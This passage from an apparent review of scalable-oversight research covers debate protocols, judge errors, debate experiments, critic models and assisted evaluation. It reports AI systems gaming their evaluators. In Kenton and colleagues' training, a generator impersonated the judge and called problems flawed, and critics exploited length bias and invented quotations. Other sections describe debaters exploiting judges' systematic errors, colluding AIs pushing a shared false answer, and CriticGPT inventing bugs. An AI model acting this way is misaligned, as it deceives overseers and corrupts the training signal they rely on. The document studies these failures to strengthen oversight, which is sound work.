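This removes most of the reward for obfuscation. Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither AI can tell which. The estimator can consistently say that the main claim is false, that exactly one part is false, and that each part has a 90% chance of being true. Whichever part the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover splits that part in the same way, the next estimate will be off by about one point. The estimator doesn't need to find the flaw, and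 a prover that doesn't know where the flaw is can't find a bad estimate to challenge.

An honest prover, too, needs protection from an estimator that gives true claims low probabilities. If the estimator does this at every level down to the last, human judgement contradicts it there. If it switches to truthful estimates partway, its new estimates contradict its earlier ones. The available rewards grow from level to level, so the honest prover gains more when the contradiction appears than it lost earlier.

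The estimator has a way around this, though, if it can spread its lie thinly enough. Suppose a true claim rests on 12 steps that all have to hold. By giving each step a 5% chance of being the one that fails, the estimator can imply that the whole claim has a 60% chance of being false. That is a large lie about the claim, but only a small one about any step, and it earns the prover little. Arguments of this kind are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require a *stable* decomposition, in which small errors about the parts have only a limited effect on the whole:

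chance that the whole is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

Here ε is the largest chance of error in any single part, and ρ measures how much the errors can multiply. For the 12-step chain, ρ is 12. The paper's example of a more stable argument is a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. If 8 of 12 trials are favourable, the majority is lost only if at least two of those 8 are wrong. A 5% chance of error in each trial can then give the whole claim at most an 8 × 5% / 2 = 20% chance of error, so ρ is 4.

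The theorem sets separate conditions for honest and dishonest provers. An honest prover is guaranteed a minimum expected reward if it can answer every smaller claim correctly and find at least one stable way to split the question. A dishonest prover gains little on average, even if its argument is unstable or obfuscated, because for any fixed prover some estimator can counter it with only moderately more computing power. When stability fails, a correct but delicate argument can lose even when both AIs have identified it as correct, though this is safer than letting a false answer win.

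An early version of the paper had an error in its definition of stability that undermined the main theorem. Three of the current authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version contains the corrected proof.

Even with the proof repaired, getting a useful signal can take a very large number of debates, because the difference in reward between honest and dishonest provers shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/ρᵈ for d levels of debate. With five levels, developers would need about 4⁵ ≈ 1,000 debates if ρ is 4, and about 250,000 if ρ is 12. The million-step simulation is a particularly bad case. Each split has two halves that both need to be right, so ρ is only 2, but there are 20 levels, so developers would need about 2²⁰ ≈ 1,000,000 debates and would gain no advantage over checking steps at random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future methods could leave mathematical claims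 to computer-checked proofs and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

Splitting a claim into many parts at once also takes a lot of computation. The bound on the estimator's computing power contains a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of parts. That factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten, so the 12 trials would be too many to handle at once.

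The theorem also does not show that training would find the estimator. The proof builds it using the correct answers, which nobody would have in a real case, so it shows only that a suitable estimator of limited size exists. The guarantee holds on average over many questions and can fail on any one of them. It also assumes that the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator then adapts to it, so developers would need a training method that keeps the estimator up to date with the prover.

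In online comments about the protocol, Irving adds that the two AIs should be the same model or very similar ones, because the estimator must be able to draw on the same knowledge as the prover. A much stronger prover may use arguments that the estimator can't defend against. The proof therefore gives little support to using a weak but trusted AI as the critic of a strong one.

### How little can the judge read?

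Human attention is probably the scarcest resource in any debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures it by *debate query complexity*, the smallest number of bits a judge must look at to be sure of the right verdict when the honest side plays well. Each bit is a single 0 or 1 from either the question or the debate.

Their main tool is cross-examination. The author writes out a whole calculation as a network of simple logic operations, each combining two bits into one. The critic points to one operation that it says is wrong. If there are 2²⁰ operations, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which one the critic means, then three more to see its two inputs and its output. That makes 23 bits for a calculation of about a million operations. In general,

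bits read ≤ log₂(number of operations) + 3

The judge's checking procedure is also a calculation, so the author can write it out too and let the critic look for a mistake in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that, for any question in PSPACE, the judge needs to read at most a constant multiple of log n bits, where n is the length of the input. The result also covers a slightly larger class, in which the judge may use a fixed table of advice for each input length. The judge cannot do much better, because it must read at least log₂ n bits if every bit of the input could affect the answer. Letting the judge choose at random what to read would lower that minimum by at most about three bits.

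For an input of a million bits, the judge needs an estimated 20 queries, however hard the problem is. This estimate is a little low, because the theorem allows for a multiple of the logarithm. If the judge's checking procedure takes n³ operations, the formula gives 3 × 20 + 3 = 63 bits, which is still a tiny fraction of the input.

Bits are harder to relate to human work. Checking one logic operation takes a moment, but deciding whether a patient's dizziness counts as a serious side effect might take a doctor an hour. The proof also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, as the 2018 theorem did, and it requires the judge's reasoning to be written out as a sequence of simple operations, which nobody can do for a doctor or, in any meaningful way, for a large language model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list both limitations as open problems, along with whether debates between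 real language models are anything like this efficient.

Training would involve too many debates for humans to judge them all, so Irving and colleagues propose using a model to predict the human verdict in most of them, as RLHF does. They argue that this model need not be as capable as the debaters if judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. However, the model adds its own errors to those of the human judges.

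### When the judge is wrong

Debate handles random mistakes by the judge well. In the halving game the judge checks one step, so a judge who makes a random mistake 1% of the time gives the wrong verdict 1% of the time. In decomposition, such mistakes can add up over many checks.

But debaters can exploit a judge's systematic mistakes. Suppose the judge is reliably wrong about a particular 1% of the steps in the simulation, or about 10,000 steps. A lying author only has to put its false step among those 10,000. The critic can find the step and point to it, but the judge will still approve it. A lying critic can also defeat a true report by leading the debate to a step that the judge wrongly rejects. Because the debaters choose which step the judge sees, a 1% error rate could become a 100% error rate, and training rewards them for learning to exploit these mistakes.

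Irving describes debate as a fast way of carrying out a huge calculation made of human judgements, in which people could in principle explore every branch of the argument instead of just one. Debate can be safe only if that slow, complete version would give a good answer even with small errors, and if training produces something close to it. Systematic human bias can make the slow version give bad answers, so debate can fail even if training works well. Irving's example is automated safety research, where AIs would propose new safety schemes. People love to believe that a new scheme might work, so a debater defending a bad one would start with an advantage.

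How serious such obstacles are depends partly on how hard the wider problem is, and people disagree sharply about that. Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, debated scalable oversight for part of a 90-minute session at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026, which gustaf (2026) transcribed in *Transcript*. Yudkowsky began by saying that "superalignment", or making AI far more capable than people behave as intended, is probably beyond current human institutions and anything much like them. Irving, who now leads research at an organisation trying to achieve it, signalled strong disagreement.

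Using several judges might protect against the blind spots of any one judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) credits this argument to Voudouris and colleagues, who showed earlier that year that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and argued that diverse juries might reduce the risk.

Suppose each judge on a diverse jury is reliably wrong on 1% of the million steps, but the judges' errors are unrelated. A lying author then needs a step on which most of the jury is wrong, and such steps are rarer than they would be if the judges all made the same errors.

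| Judges | Steps on which the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 10,000 |
| 3 | about 300 |
| 5 | about 10 |
| 7 | fewer than 1, on average |

Three judges would be a weak defence, because the author can search for one of the 300 steps. With seven judges, there would usually be no such step to find. But a jury fails when its judges share errors, as majority voting does in decomposition. If every judge misses errors in the same 0.1% of the steps, the author has 1,000 places to hide a lie, however large the jury.

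A debate procedure could also withhold its verdict when the argument leads to a kind of question the judges haven't been tested on. That would avoid some wrong verdicts, but if the questions people most need help with are mostly of that kind, it would rarely give them an answer. Carro and colleagues tried juries and found that weighted voting made human judges more accurate, but no form of voting or discussion significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges.

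## Do judges do better after hearing a debate?

In two 2022 studies summarised by Kenton and colleagues, people who heard one or two turns of argument about a long story did not answer hard questions about it significantly better. Longer debates between skilled people helped in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), where judges couldn't read the stories being debated. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy, in which they heard from a single adviser. When AIs argued instead of people, the difference disappeared (78% for debate, 80% for consultancy). Judges rated the AI debaters as much worse than the human ones at engaging with their opponents' arguments.

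In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues found that debate between AIs beat consultancy, in which a single AI advises the judge, and that judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. Julian Michael mentions a weakness in this comparison in *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, and since the consultant was wrong half the time, consultancy could hardly do better than guessing. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) repeated the test with a better-calibrated judge and with debaters trained against copies of themselves, and stronger debaters still made the judge more accurate. But in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues found that debate helped little or not at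 all on mathematics, coding and logic questions where the judge could see everything the debaters could.

When the judge can't read the story, a debater who has read it can help by quoting the sentence that settles the question. The judge needs no special skill to understand that sentence, but a lone adviser defending the wrong answer will leave it out. Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story too, so some of the early gains probably came from giving judges evidence they lacked rather than from helping them evaluate it.

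The drug reviewer is somewhere in between. A critic who quotes the footnote helps the reviewer in the same way that a debater who quotes a hidden story helps a judge. But if the dispute is about whether a statistical correction was appropriate, the reviewer could read every relevant sentence and still not know who is right.

### What debate is compared with

Consultancy is meant to stand in for ordinary RLHF, where an evaluator sees one AI's case for its own work. In the usual version, however, the adviser is assigned an answer to defend. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human advisers assigned the wrong answer fooled the judges 40% of the time, so judges were right 60% of the time with dishonest advisers. Their reported accuracy across all advisers was 74%. If half the advisers were dishonest, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with the honest ones.

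Real AI systems are not wrong half the time on most tasks. Suppose an adviser chooses its own answer and is right 80% of the time, and suppose judges respond to right and wrong answers as they did in the experiment. Consultancy would then score

0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 60% ≈ 82%

which is almost as good as the 84% for debate. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how often the adviser has to lie. Judges would still accept 40% of the wrong answers, though, and training would reward every one of them.

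In *open consultancy*, the AI argues for whatever answer it came up with, so it is not forced to lie. It is a more realistic baseline and is harder for debate to beat.

### When the judge can see everything

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared debate with open consultancy on 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test that requires the solver to produce exactly the right grid. A strong model proposed a solution. In the debates, a second copy of the model then said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge, which could see the problem and the solution, decided whether the solution was correct. No models were trained in this experiment.

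Elasky and colleagues scored judges by *macro-F1* rather than accuracy, because a judge that approves every solution is right whenever the proposer is. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect ones. Each F1 score combines the share of solutions of that kind that the judge identifies with how often those identifications are right. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves all of them has 70% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.41, the average of 0.82 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones.

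| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over open consultancy | Judge did its own checking (consultancy → debate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points (7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
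| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

In the three successful pairings, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. The drop matters because training reinforces any wrong solution the judge approves. The extra computation does not explain the gain, at least on code, because adding a second independent consultant did not produce the same gain.

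Elasky and colleagues think debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says instead of summarising it. Both conditions failed in the two unsuccessful pairings. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. The last column of the table shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had worked through the problem itself. The gpt-oss judge largely stopped doing so once it had a critic.

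In all five pairings, the strong model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, but this helps the judge only if the strong model is also better at checking than the judge is.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and because both conditions failed together, it is unclear which mattered more. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, later added mathematics problems and described the requirement as a minimum level of judge capability. If that is right, a judge's ability to solve the task alone is a poor measure of that capability. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself and gained a lot from debate, while the gpt-oss judge solved 59% of the programming problems and gained almost nothing, although the tasks differ too much for a clean comparison.

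Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Adding rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged in the successful pairings. After hearing the critic, judges had scores within three points of the critic's own, so they were mostly adopting its opinion. This was safe because the critic could agree with a good solution. A judge that follows its critic so closely could be easy to exploit once training rewards the critic for winning.

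### Training the debaters

Kenton and colleagues had one model play both sides of a debate on competition mathematics before a weaker, unchanging judge. The model wrote a solution as the *generator* and attacked it as the *critic*. They rewarded the critic for winning by giving it whatever share of the judge's votes the generator lost. In the baseline, the generator faced the judge without a critic.

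To see whether the judge was being fooled, they tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between its verdicts and the correct answers. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong solutions the judge accepts, and FN and TN are the numbers of right and wrong solutions it rejects. Suppose 700 of 1,000 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 630 of those and 60 of the wrong ones, for an MCC of 0.69. If the model then learns to sound more convincing, the judge might accept 690 right solutions and 240 wrong ones. The average reward would rise from 69% to 93%, while the MCC would fall to 0.33.

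The baseline followed this pattern, with reward rising while the judge's MCC steadily fell. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer. Debate also raised the generator's peak accuracy by about two points, closing a little under half the gap to the accuracy reached by training on the correct answers.

The results after the peak probably matter more than those two points. With further training, baseline accuracy declined while accuracy under debate held steady. Developers can't see when accuracy has peaked on tasks where the correct answers are unknown, so they need a method whose accuracy doesn't fall if they train for too long.

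The baseline generator used obvious tricks, such as inserting comments that impersonated the judge and declaring difficult problems to be flawed. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained impersonation. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Under debate, the generator still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed, but impersonation did not become common.

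The critic also learned to exploit the judge's bias towards long answers. In early experiments without a length limit, its attacks grew longer and longer, and it won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words fixed this, although the critic's attacks still included bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge reject the solution. By the end of training, a critic instructed to be an honest broker behaved just like one instructed to attack, because both earned the same reward for winning.

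This matters less than it might seem, because developers would use only the generator's first answer. A critic that blusters can still force the generator to write better solutions. But the word limit can make some flaws hard to explain. A critic can point out a footnote on page 140 in 150 words, but it might need several pages to explain why a statistical model is unsuitable.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then began inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the generator reply in a third turn helped a lot, and the weakened judge then had nearly the same accuracy as the normal judge had with two turns.

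The gain in peak accuracy is somewhat uncertain because it is based on three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with the correct answers. The paper reports a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but describes this figure as overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

In a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, as Kenton and colleagues describe it, the generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge became less reliable over time. The starting model could already solve most of the problems, so the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments) to make the task harder. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this explains much of the difference between the two experiments' results. That is plausible, since a critic that rarely sees a real mistake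 has little to gain from learning to find one. But Kenton and colleagues' own critic also dominated the debate until they limited the length of its output, so the rules of the debate may matter as much as the difficulty of the problems.

### People as judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Across 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions, both groups judged more accurately after debate than after consultancy, though the benefit was greater for those with mainstream views. Among mainstream judges who stayed wrong, confidence rose about twice as much after consultancy as after debate.

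Carro and colleagues tested people on scientific and technological developments that most of them knew little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Consultancy did not significantly change accuracy (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

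This result is weaker than you might expect from a study with 507 participants. They were split across five experiments, and the percentages for the ordinary debate are consistent with a group of 92 people, in which the number of correct answers rose from 38 to 53. The group also started below 50%, the score expected from guessing. If the debate had only confused everyone into guessing, accuracy would still have risen by 8.7 points, more than half of the observed gain. The consultancy group started near 50%, so guessing would have barely changed its accuracy.

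Across the debate and group-discussion experiments, people who were at least 85% confident after reading a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. An overseer who acted only on these confident verdicts would have to leave more than 70% of the questions undecided.

AI judges gave mixed results on the same debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemini 2.5 Pro's barely changed. This may be partly because these judges could already answer most of the questions correctly, so a debate could add little and had more chances to mislead them. But Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, so that can't be the whole explanation.

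Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to hold false beliefs, as a substitute for human misconceptions. After the debates, the accuracy of these judges rose from 3.5% to 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. These numbers are hard to interpret because, unlike a mistaken person, a model that sticks to a false belief about supersonic aircraft may simply be following instructions.

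A debate's style can also mislead people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read one AI debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used one of four rhetorical tricks: repeating its opening framing to anchor the reader, arguing from logical fallacies, using needless jargon or writing at greater length. These tricks moved verdicts towards the side using them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant by itself.

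The effect could be smaller or larger in practice. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one of six AI judges and had backfired with none, so they tested rhetoric that had already shown some promise. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, which a judge might reasonably take into account. The effect could be larger if an AI trained for thousands of rounds to find what works on people, which none had done in this study. Only one side used a trick in each debate. If both sides learned the same tricks, their effects might partly cancel out.

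The study also found that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain the difference, because each of the four mysteries kept the same order throughout, and the two in which the truthful side spoke first may just have been easier. Judges who explained their verdicts by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, so asking judges to look for such evidence might help.

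Liu and colleagues found that style can influence a debate's judge. They did not include a consultancy condition, so their results don't show whether style would influence someone listening to a single adviser even more.

### Letting the AIs agree

If rewarding persuasion causes these problems, perhaps the AIs should try to settle their differences instead. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, using 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two AIs disagreed and exactly one was right. In debate, each AI had to defend its first answer for five turns. In *disagreement resolution*, the AIs looked for the point their disagreement depended on, and either could switch to the other's answer. A weaker judge then read the exchange.

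Judges were right 62.1% of the time after disagreement resolution, 57.0% after reading separate cases from two AIs that did not interact, and 49.2% after a debate. Guessing would score 50%, since one of the two proposed answers was always right. On average, then, the debates did not help these judges choose between the answers, although one judge did considerably better than chance on some question sets.

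Disagreement resolution did better mainly because the AIs, in effect, made the decision for the judge. They reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and the judge almost always accepted their answer. The more accurate AI in each pair was right 64.6% of the time before any discussion, so an overseer who always trusted that AI would have done slightly better than one who used the procedure. Discussion sometimes made judges less accurate. For one pair of AIs on the hardest questions, judges scored about 38% after disagreement resolution, compared with about 57% after reading the two separate cases.

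Jiang and colleagues assume that both AIs are trying to be right. If both are instead trying to get the same false answer accepted, disagreement resolution ends in their agreement and the judge gets no warning. Collusion is also a problem for debate, but debate rewards one AI for objecting. Debate's disadvantage also depended on the judge. For the pair of AIs tested with a wider range of judges, disagreement resolution led by 6.3 points with the weakest judges, while debate led by about three points with stronger ones.

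### Why the experiments disagree

The clearest pattern is that debate helps when the debaters can give the judge something the judge lacks but can check. Quotations from a hidden story meet both requirements, as do inputs that make a program fail. A long argument about graduate-level physics may meet neither if the judge is a small language model. This would explain why experiments with hidden texts succeeded first, and why the judges in Elasky and colleagues' study improved only when they had a better-informed critic and checked its claims.

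A method can barely improve judges' verdicts at first and still prevent them from getting worse during training. Most of the experiments measured judges once, with debaters that had not been trained against them. They therefore could not have detected the main benefit Kenton and colleagues found, which was that the judge stayed reliable while the generator was learning to win. They also could not have detected a critic that starts out honest and learns to bluff.

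It is still unclear whether the critic needs training. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment looked for a substitute for training that needs fewer resources. For each of 28 questions in programming, ARC puzzles and formal proofs, it generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. It then selected the solutions that a weak judge scored highest, as training would tend to do. On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy, and adding a critic prevented this. But choosing the most damaging critiques worked no better there than using ordinary ones.

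That seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' early experiments, in which critics that did not learn alongside the generator were no better than having no critic. One possible explanation is that a generator in real training can learn a trick that works on a fixed critic for every question, which it cannot learn when the critic only selects among 50 existing solutions. Arcadia Alignment names this as a limitation of its method, but nobody has tested whether it explains the difference.

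The results on rebuttals are also mixed. Rebuttals didn't help in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, or with Kenton and colleagues' normal judge. They did help Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge, whose critic was inventing quotations, so rebuttals may be useful mainly when there is a dishonest critique to correct. That doesn't explain why rebuttals in Arcadia Alignment's results raised accuracy on programming and puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs.

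Kenton and colleagues also don't know why debate stopped improving accuracy before it reached what training on the correct answers achieved. One clue comes from a side experiment in which they used the correct answers to train a critic to classify solutions as right or wrong. It learned reasonably well, but when they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. Getting a weaker judge to agree was a separate skill from recognising a bad solution, and harder to learn.

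## Can AI assistants make evaluators better?

Developers train or ask an assistant to help the reviewer reach the right verdict, whereas in a debate they reward the critic for beating an opponent. The assistant can do anywhere from a little of the reviewing to nearly all of it.

An assistant that only answers questions takes over the least of the reviewer's work. If the reviewer asks how many patients left the drug trials early and why, it can point to the footnote on page 140 within seconds, but the reviewer has to think to ask. A critic reads the report unprompted and lists whatever looks wrong, such as safety tables that cover only 3,700 of the 4,000 patients, and the reviewer checks the list. An AI judge gives the verdict itself, and the reviewer may only write the standards it should apply. Handing over more of the work saves the reviewer more time, but leaves them knowing less about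 the report if the AI gets it wrong.

### Assistants that help train the next system

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) suggested building up AI help with evaluation in stages. Under *recursive reward modelling*, people train assistants on evaluation tasks they can judge unaided, then judge harder work with those assistants' help. A reward model is the model that predicts people's ratings in RLHF.

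For drug reports, people might start with an assistant that finds every patient count in a document. They can check its work themselves, so they rate it and use the ratings to train the assistant. With its help, they can rate a second assistant that judges whether a table accounts for every patient. Using both, they can rate a third that reviews whole safety chapters. Eventually, with a full set of assistants, they can grade 200-page reports, and their grades are used to train the system that writes the reports.

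Leike and colleagues describe this as a form of iterated amplification. In the original form, a model learns to copy a team's answers. Here, each system learns from an assisted person's ratings, so it can discover better methods than the person or the assistants would have thought of. It can also learn to get high ratings for bad work.

The scheme requires evaluating an output to be easier than producing it at every stage, because bad ratings at one stage spoil the training of every stage above it. Leike and colleagues note that this condition fails when the output is just "yes" or "no", since judging the answer is as hard as answering the question. They argue that asking for an explanation restores the advantage, because explanations are typically easier to check than to produce. This argument is weaker when the explanation is a 200-page report written to earn approval.

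Evaluators also have to cover every aspect of the work. Leike and colleagues give the example of an AI that writes a fantasy novel while assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the prose. If no assistant checks whether the plot comes from someone else's book, training does nothing to discourage copying. They propose having one AI list the aspects to evaluate and another look for gaps in the list.

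They leave open whether mistakes grow from stage to stage. Suppose each stage adds one percentage point of error and also passes on some multiple r of the error from the stage below:

error at this stage = 1% + r × (error at the previous stage)

The error stays below 2% if r is 0.5, but reaches 13% by the fifth stage if r is 1.5. Nobody knows whether r is below or above 1 for real assistants.

Any kind of help also depends on the assistant catching flaws the evaluator would miss. If both overlook the same flaws, the evaluator catches no more than before but feels more confident because the assistant found nothing either.

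### What people achieved with a chatbot

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues ran the first sandwiching experiment with the simplest kind of help. People answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model that was often wrong. Some questions came from specialised exams, and the rest were about stories that participants had only five minutes to consult.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed stories |
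|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone | 57% | 59% |
| Model with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four assisted people, voting | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People assisted by the model clearly did better than the model alone and better than they did without help. They asked the model for single facts before asking for an answer, posed each option as a separate true-or-false question, and requested quotations they could look up in the story.

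The experiment was small, with four people per task and 100 questions in each condition. Bowman and colleagues had removed one person from each group for doing too well without help, which fits the sandwiching design but excludes the people help was least likely to benefit. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn when to trust the model in a way a real overseer can't. They also became overconfident. When the group vote on an exam question showed near certainty, it was right only 81% of the time.

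It's also unclear how much overseeing the participants did. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that on the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suggest the result came from a simpler strategy, in which people answered if they knew and otherwise accepted what the model said.

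A rough calculation supports them. With four options, someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest will score 57%, as the unassisted people did. If that person instead accepts the model's answer whenever they would have guessed, and the model is right on 57% of those questions, the score becomes

43% + 57% × 57% ≈ 75%

which is what the assisted people scored. For the stories, the same calculation gives 72%, below the actual 77%, so looking up quotations may have added something there. But a person who combines two sources of knowledge in this way never needs to notice that the model is wrong about something they don't know. This advantage will shrink as models come to know nearly everything their evaluators know.

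### Critics that look for flaws

A critic addresses that problem more directly, because it gives the evaluator something specific to check. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022) trained language models at OpenAI to imitate critiques written by humans. They then asked people to find as many flaws as they could in short summaries of texts. Some people also saw eight critiques written by the model.

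To test whether this helped people see real flaws, the researchers had writers produce misleading summaries and record the flaw they had planted in each. People found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it, so they missed more than half even with help. The writers judged about the same share of people's complaints valid in both cases (73% without help, 71% with it), so people weren't just accepting whatever the critic suggested.

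Larger models wrote better critiques of their own work, even though that work was harder to criticize. But Saunders and colleagues also found that a model could often detect a bad summary even when it could not or did not explain what was wrong. To measure this, they trained the same model to estimate whether a summary had a flaw and to describe the flaw. Its estimates were better than its descriptions, and the gap did not clearly close as models grew.

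For the drug reviewer, this could mean an assistant that gives the report a 90% chance of being flawed but points out only typing errors. The estimate might rest on a real pattern in the tables or on something irrelevant, like clumsy writing. The reviewer can use it to decide how closely to examine the report, but can't check it as they would a footnote.

OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, reviewed computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. The programmers checked that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered program, and the researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT by RLHF. Because the raters knew where the bug was, they could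 tell a critique that had found it from one that merely sounded expert.

CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless.

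It invented bugs as well. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this by generating several critiques and choosing the one with the highest

score = predicted human rating + λ × number of passages criticised

With a larger λ, CriticGPT finds more real bugs but also reports more nonexistent ones. Programmers who started from CriticGPT's critique caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone but reported fewer nonexistent ones. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they helped mainly by filtering what it wrote.

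Even if a person can filter out the flaws a critic invents, doing so takes time. Suppose the drug report makes 1,000 claims, five of them seriously wrong, and the critic finds four of the five. If it also objects to 5% of the sound claims, the reviewer gets about 54 complaints. At ten minutes each, checking them takes nine hours, longer than the day allows. If it objects to only 1%, the reviewer gets about 14 complaints and finishes in under two and a half hours.

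### When help misleads the evaluator

The participants in Recchia and colleagues' own experiments knew little about the subjects, so they couldn't rely on the simple strategy. In one experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could talk to a chatbot that had answered exactly three of the four correctly when the researchers asked it directly, and they knew it was right most of the time.

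People were right 55% of the time before talking to the chatbot and 71% afterwards. The chatbot alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting its original answer. When that answer was wrong, they still reached the right one in 72 of 192 cases, and in 20 of those the chatbot had switched to the right answer during the conversation. Their overall score implies that they also rejected about 18% of its right answers. Relative to the chatbot's 75%, the corrections added about 9 percentage points and the mistaken rejections subtracted about 13.

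Half the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate when the chatbot was wrong but did not significantly change their overall accuracy. An overseer might still want this, since accepting a wrong answer during training does more harm than rejecting a correct one.

The other experiment gave evaluators much better conditions. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each and asked them to spend about 20 minutes researching each question online. They all saw GPT-4's answer and explanation before starting the research, and half also got a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that might help them check the answer. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%. Ten others who used no AI scored 73%, though individual scores in that group ranged from 50% to 90%.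 The freelancers did around 1,700 hours of research and were no more accurate than if they had copied GPT-4's answers.

Part of the problem was that the lists were mediocre. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would help. More worryingly, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers even when they were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong explanation can contain many true statements, and each one that checks out feels like support for the conclusion. A drug reviewer who checks ten figures and finds them all correct will trust the report more, even though none of the ten concerns the missing patients.

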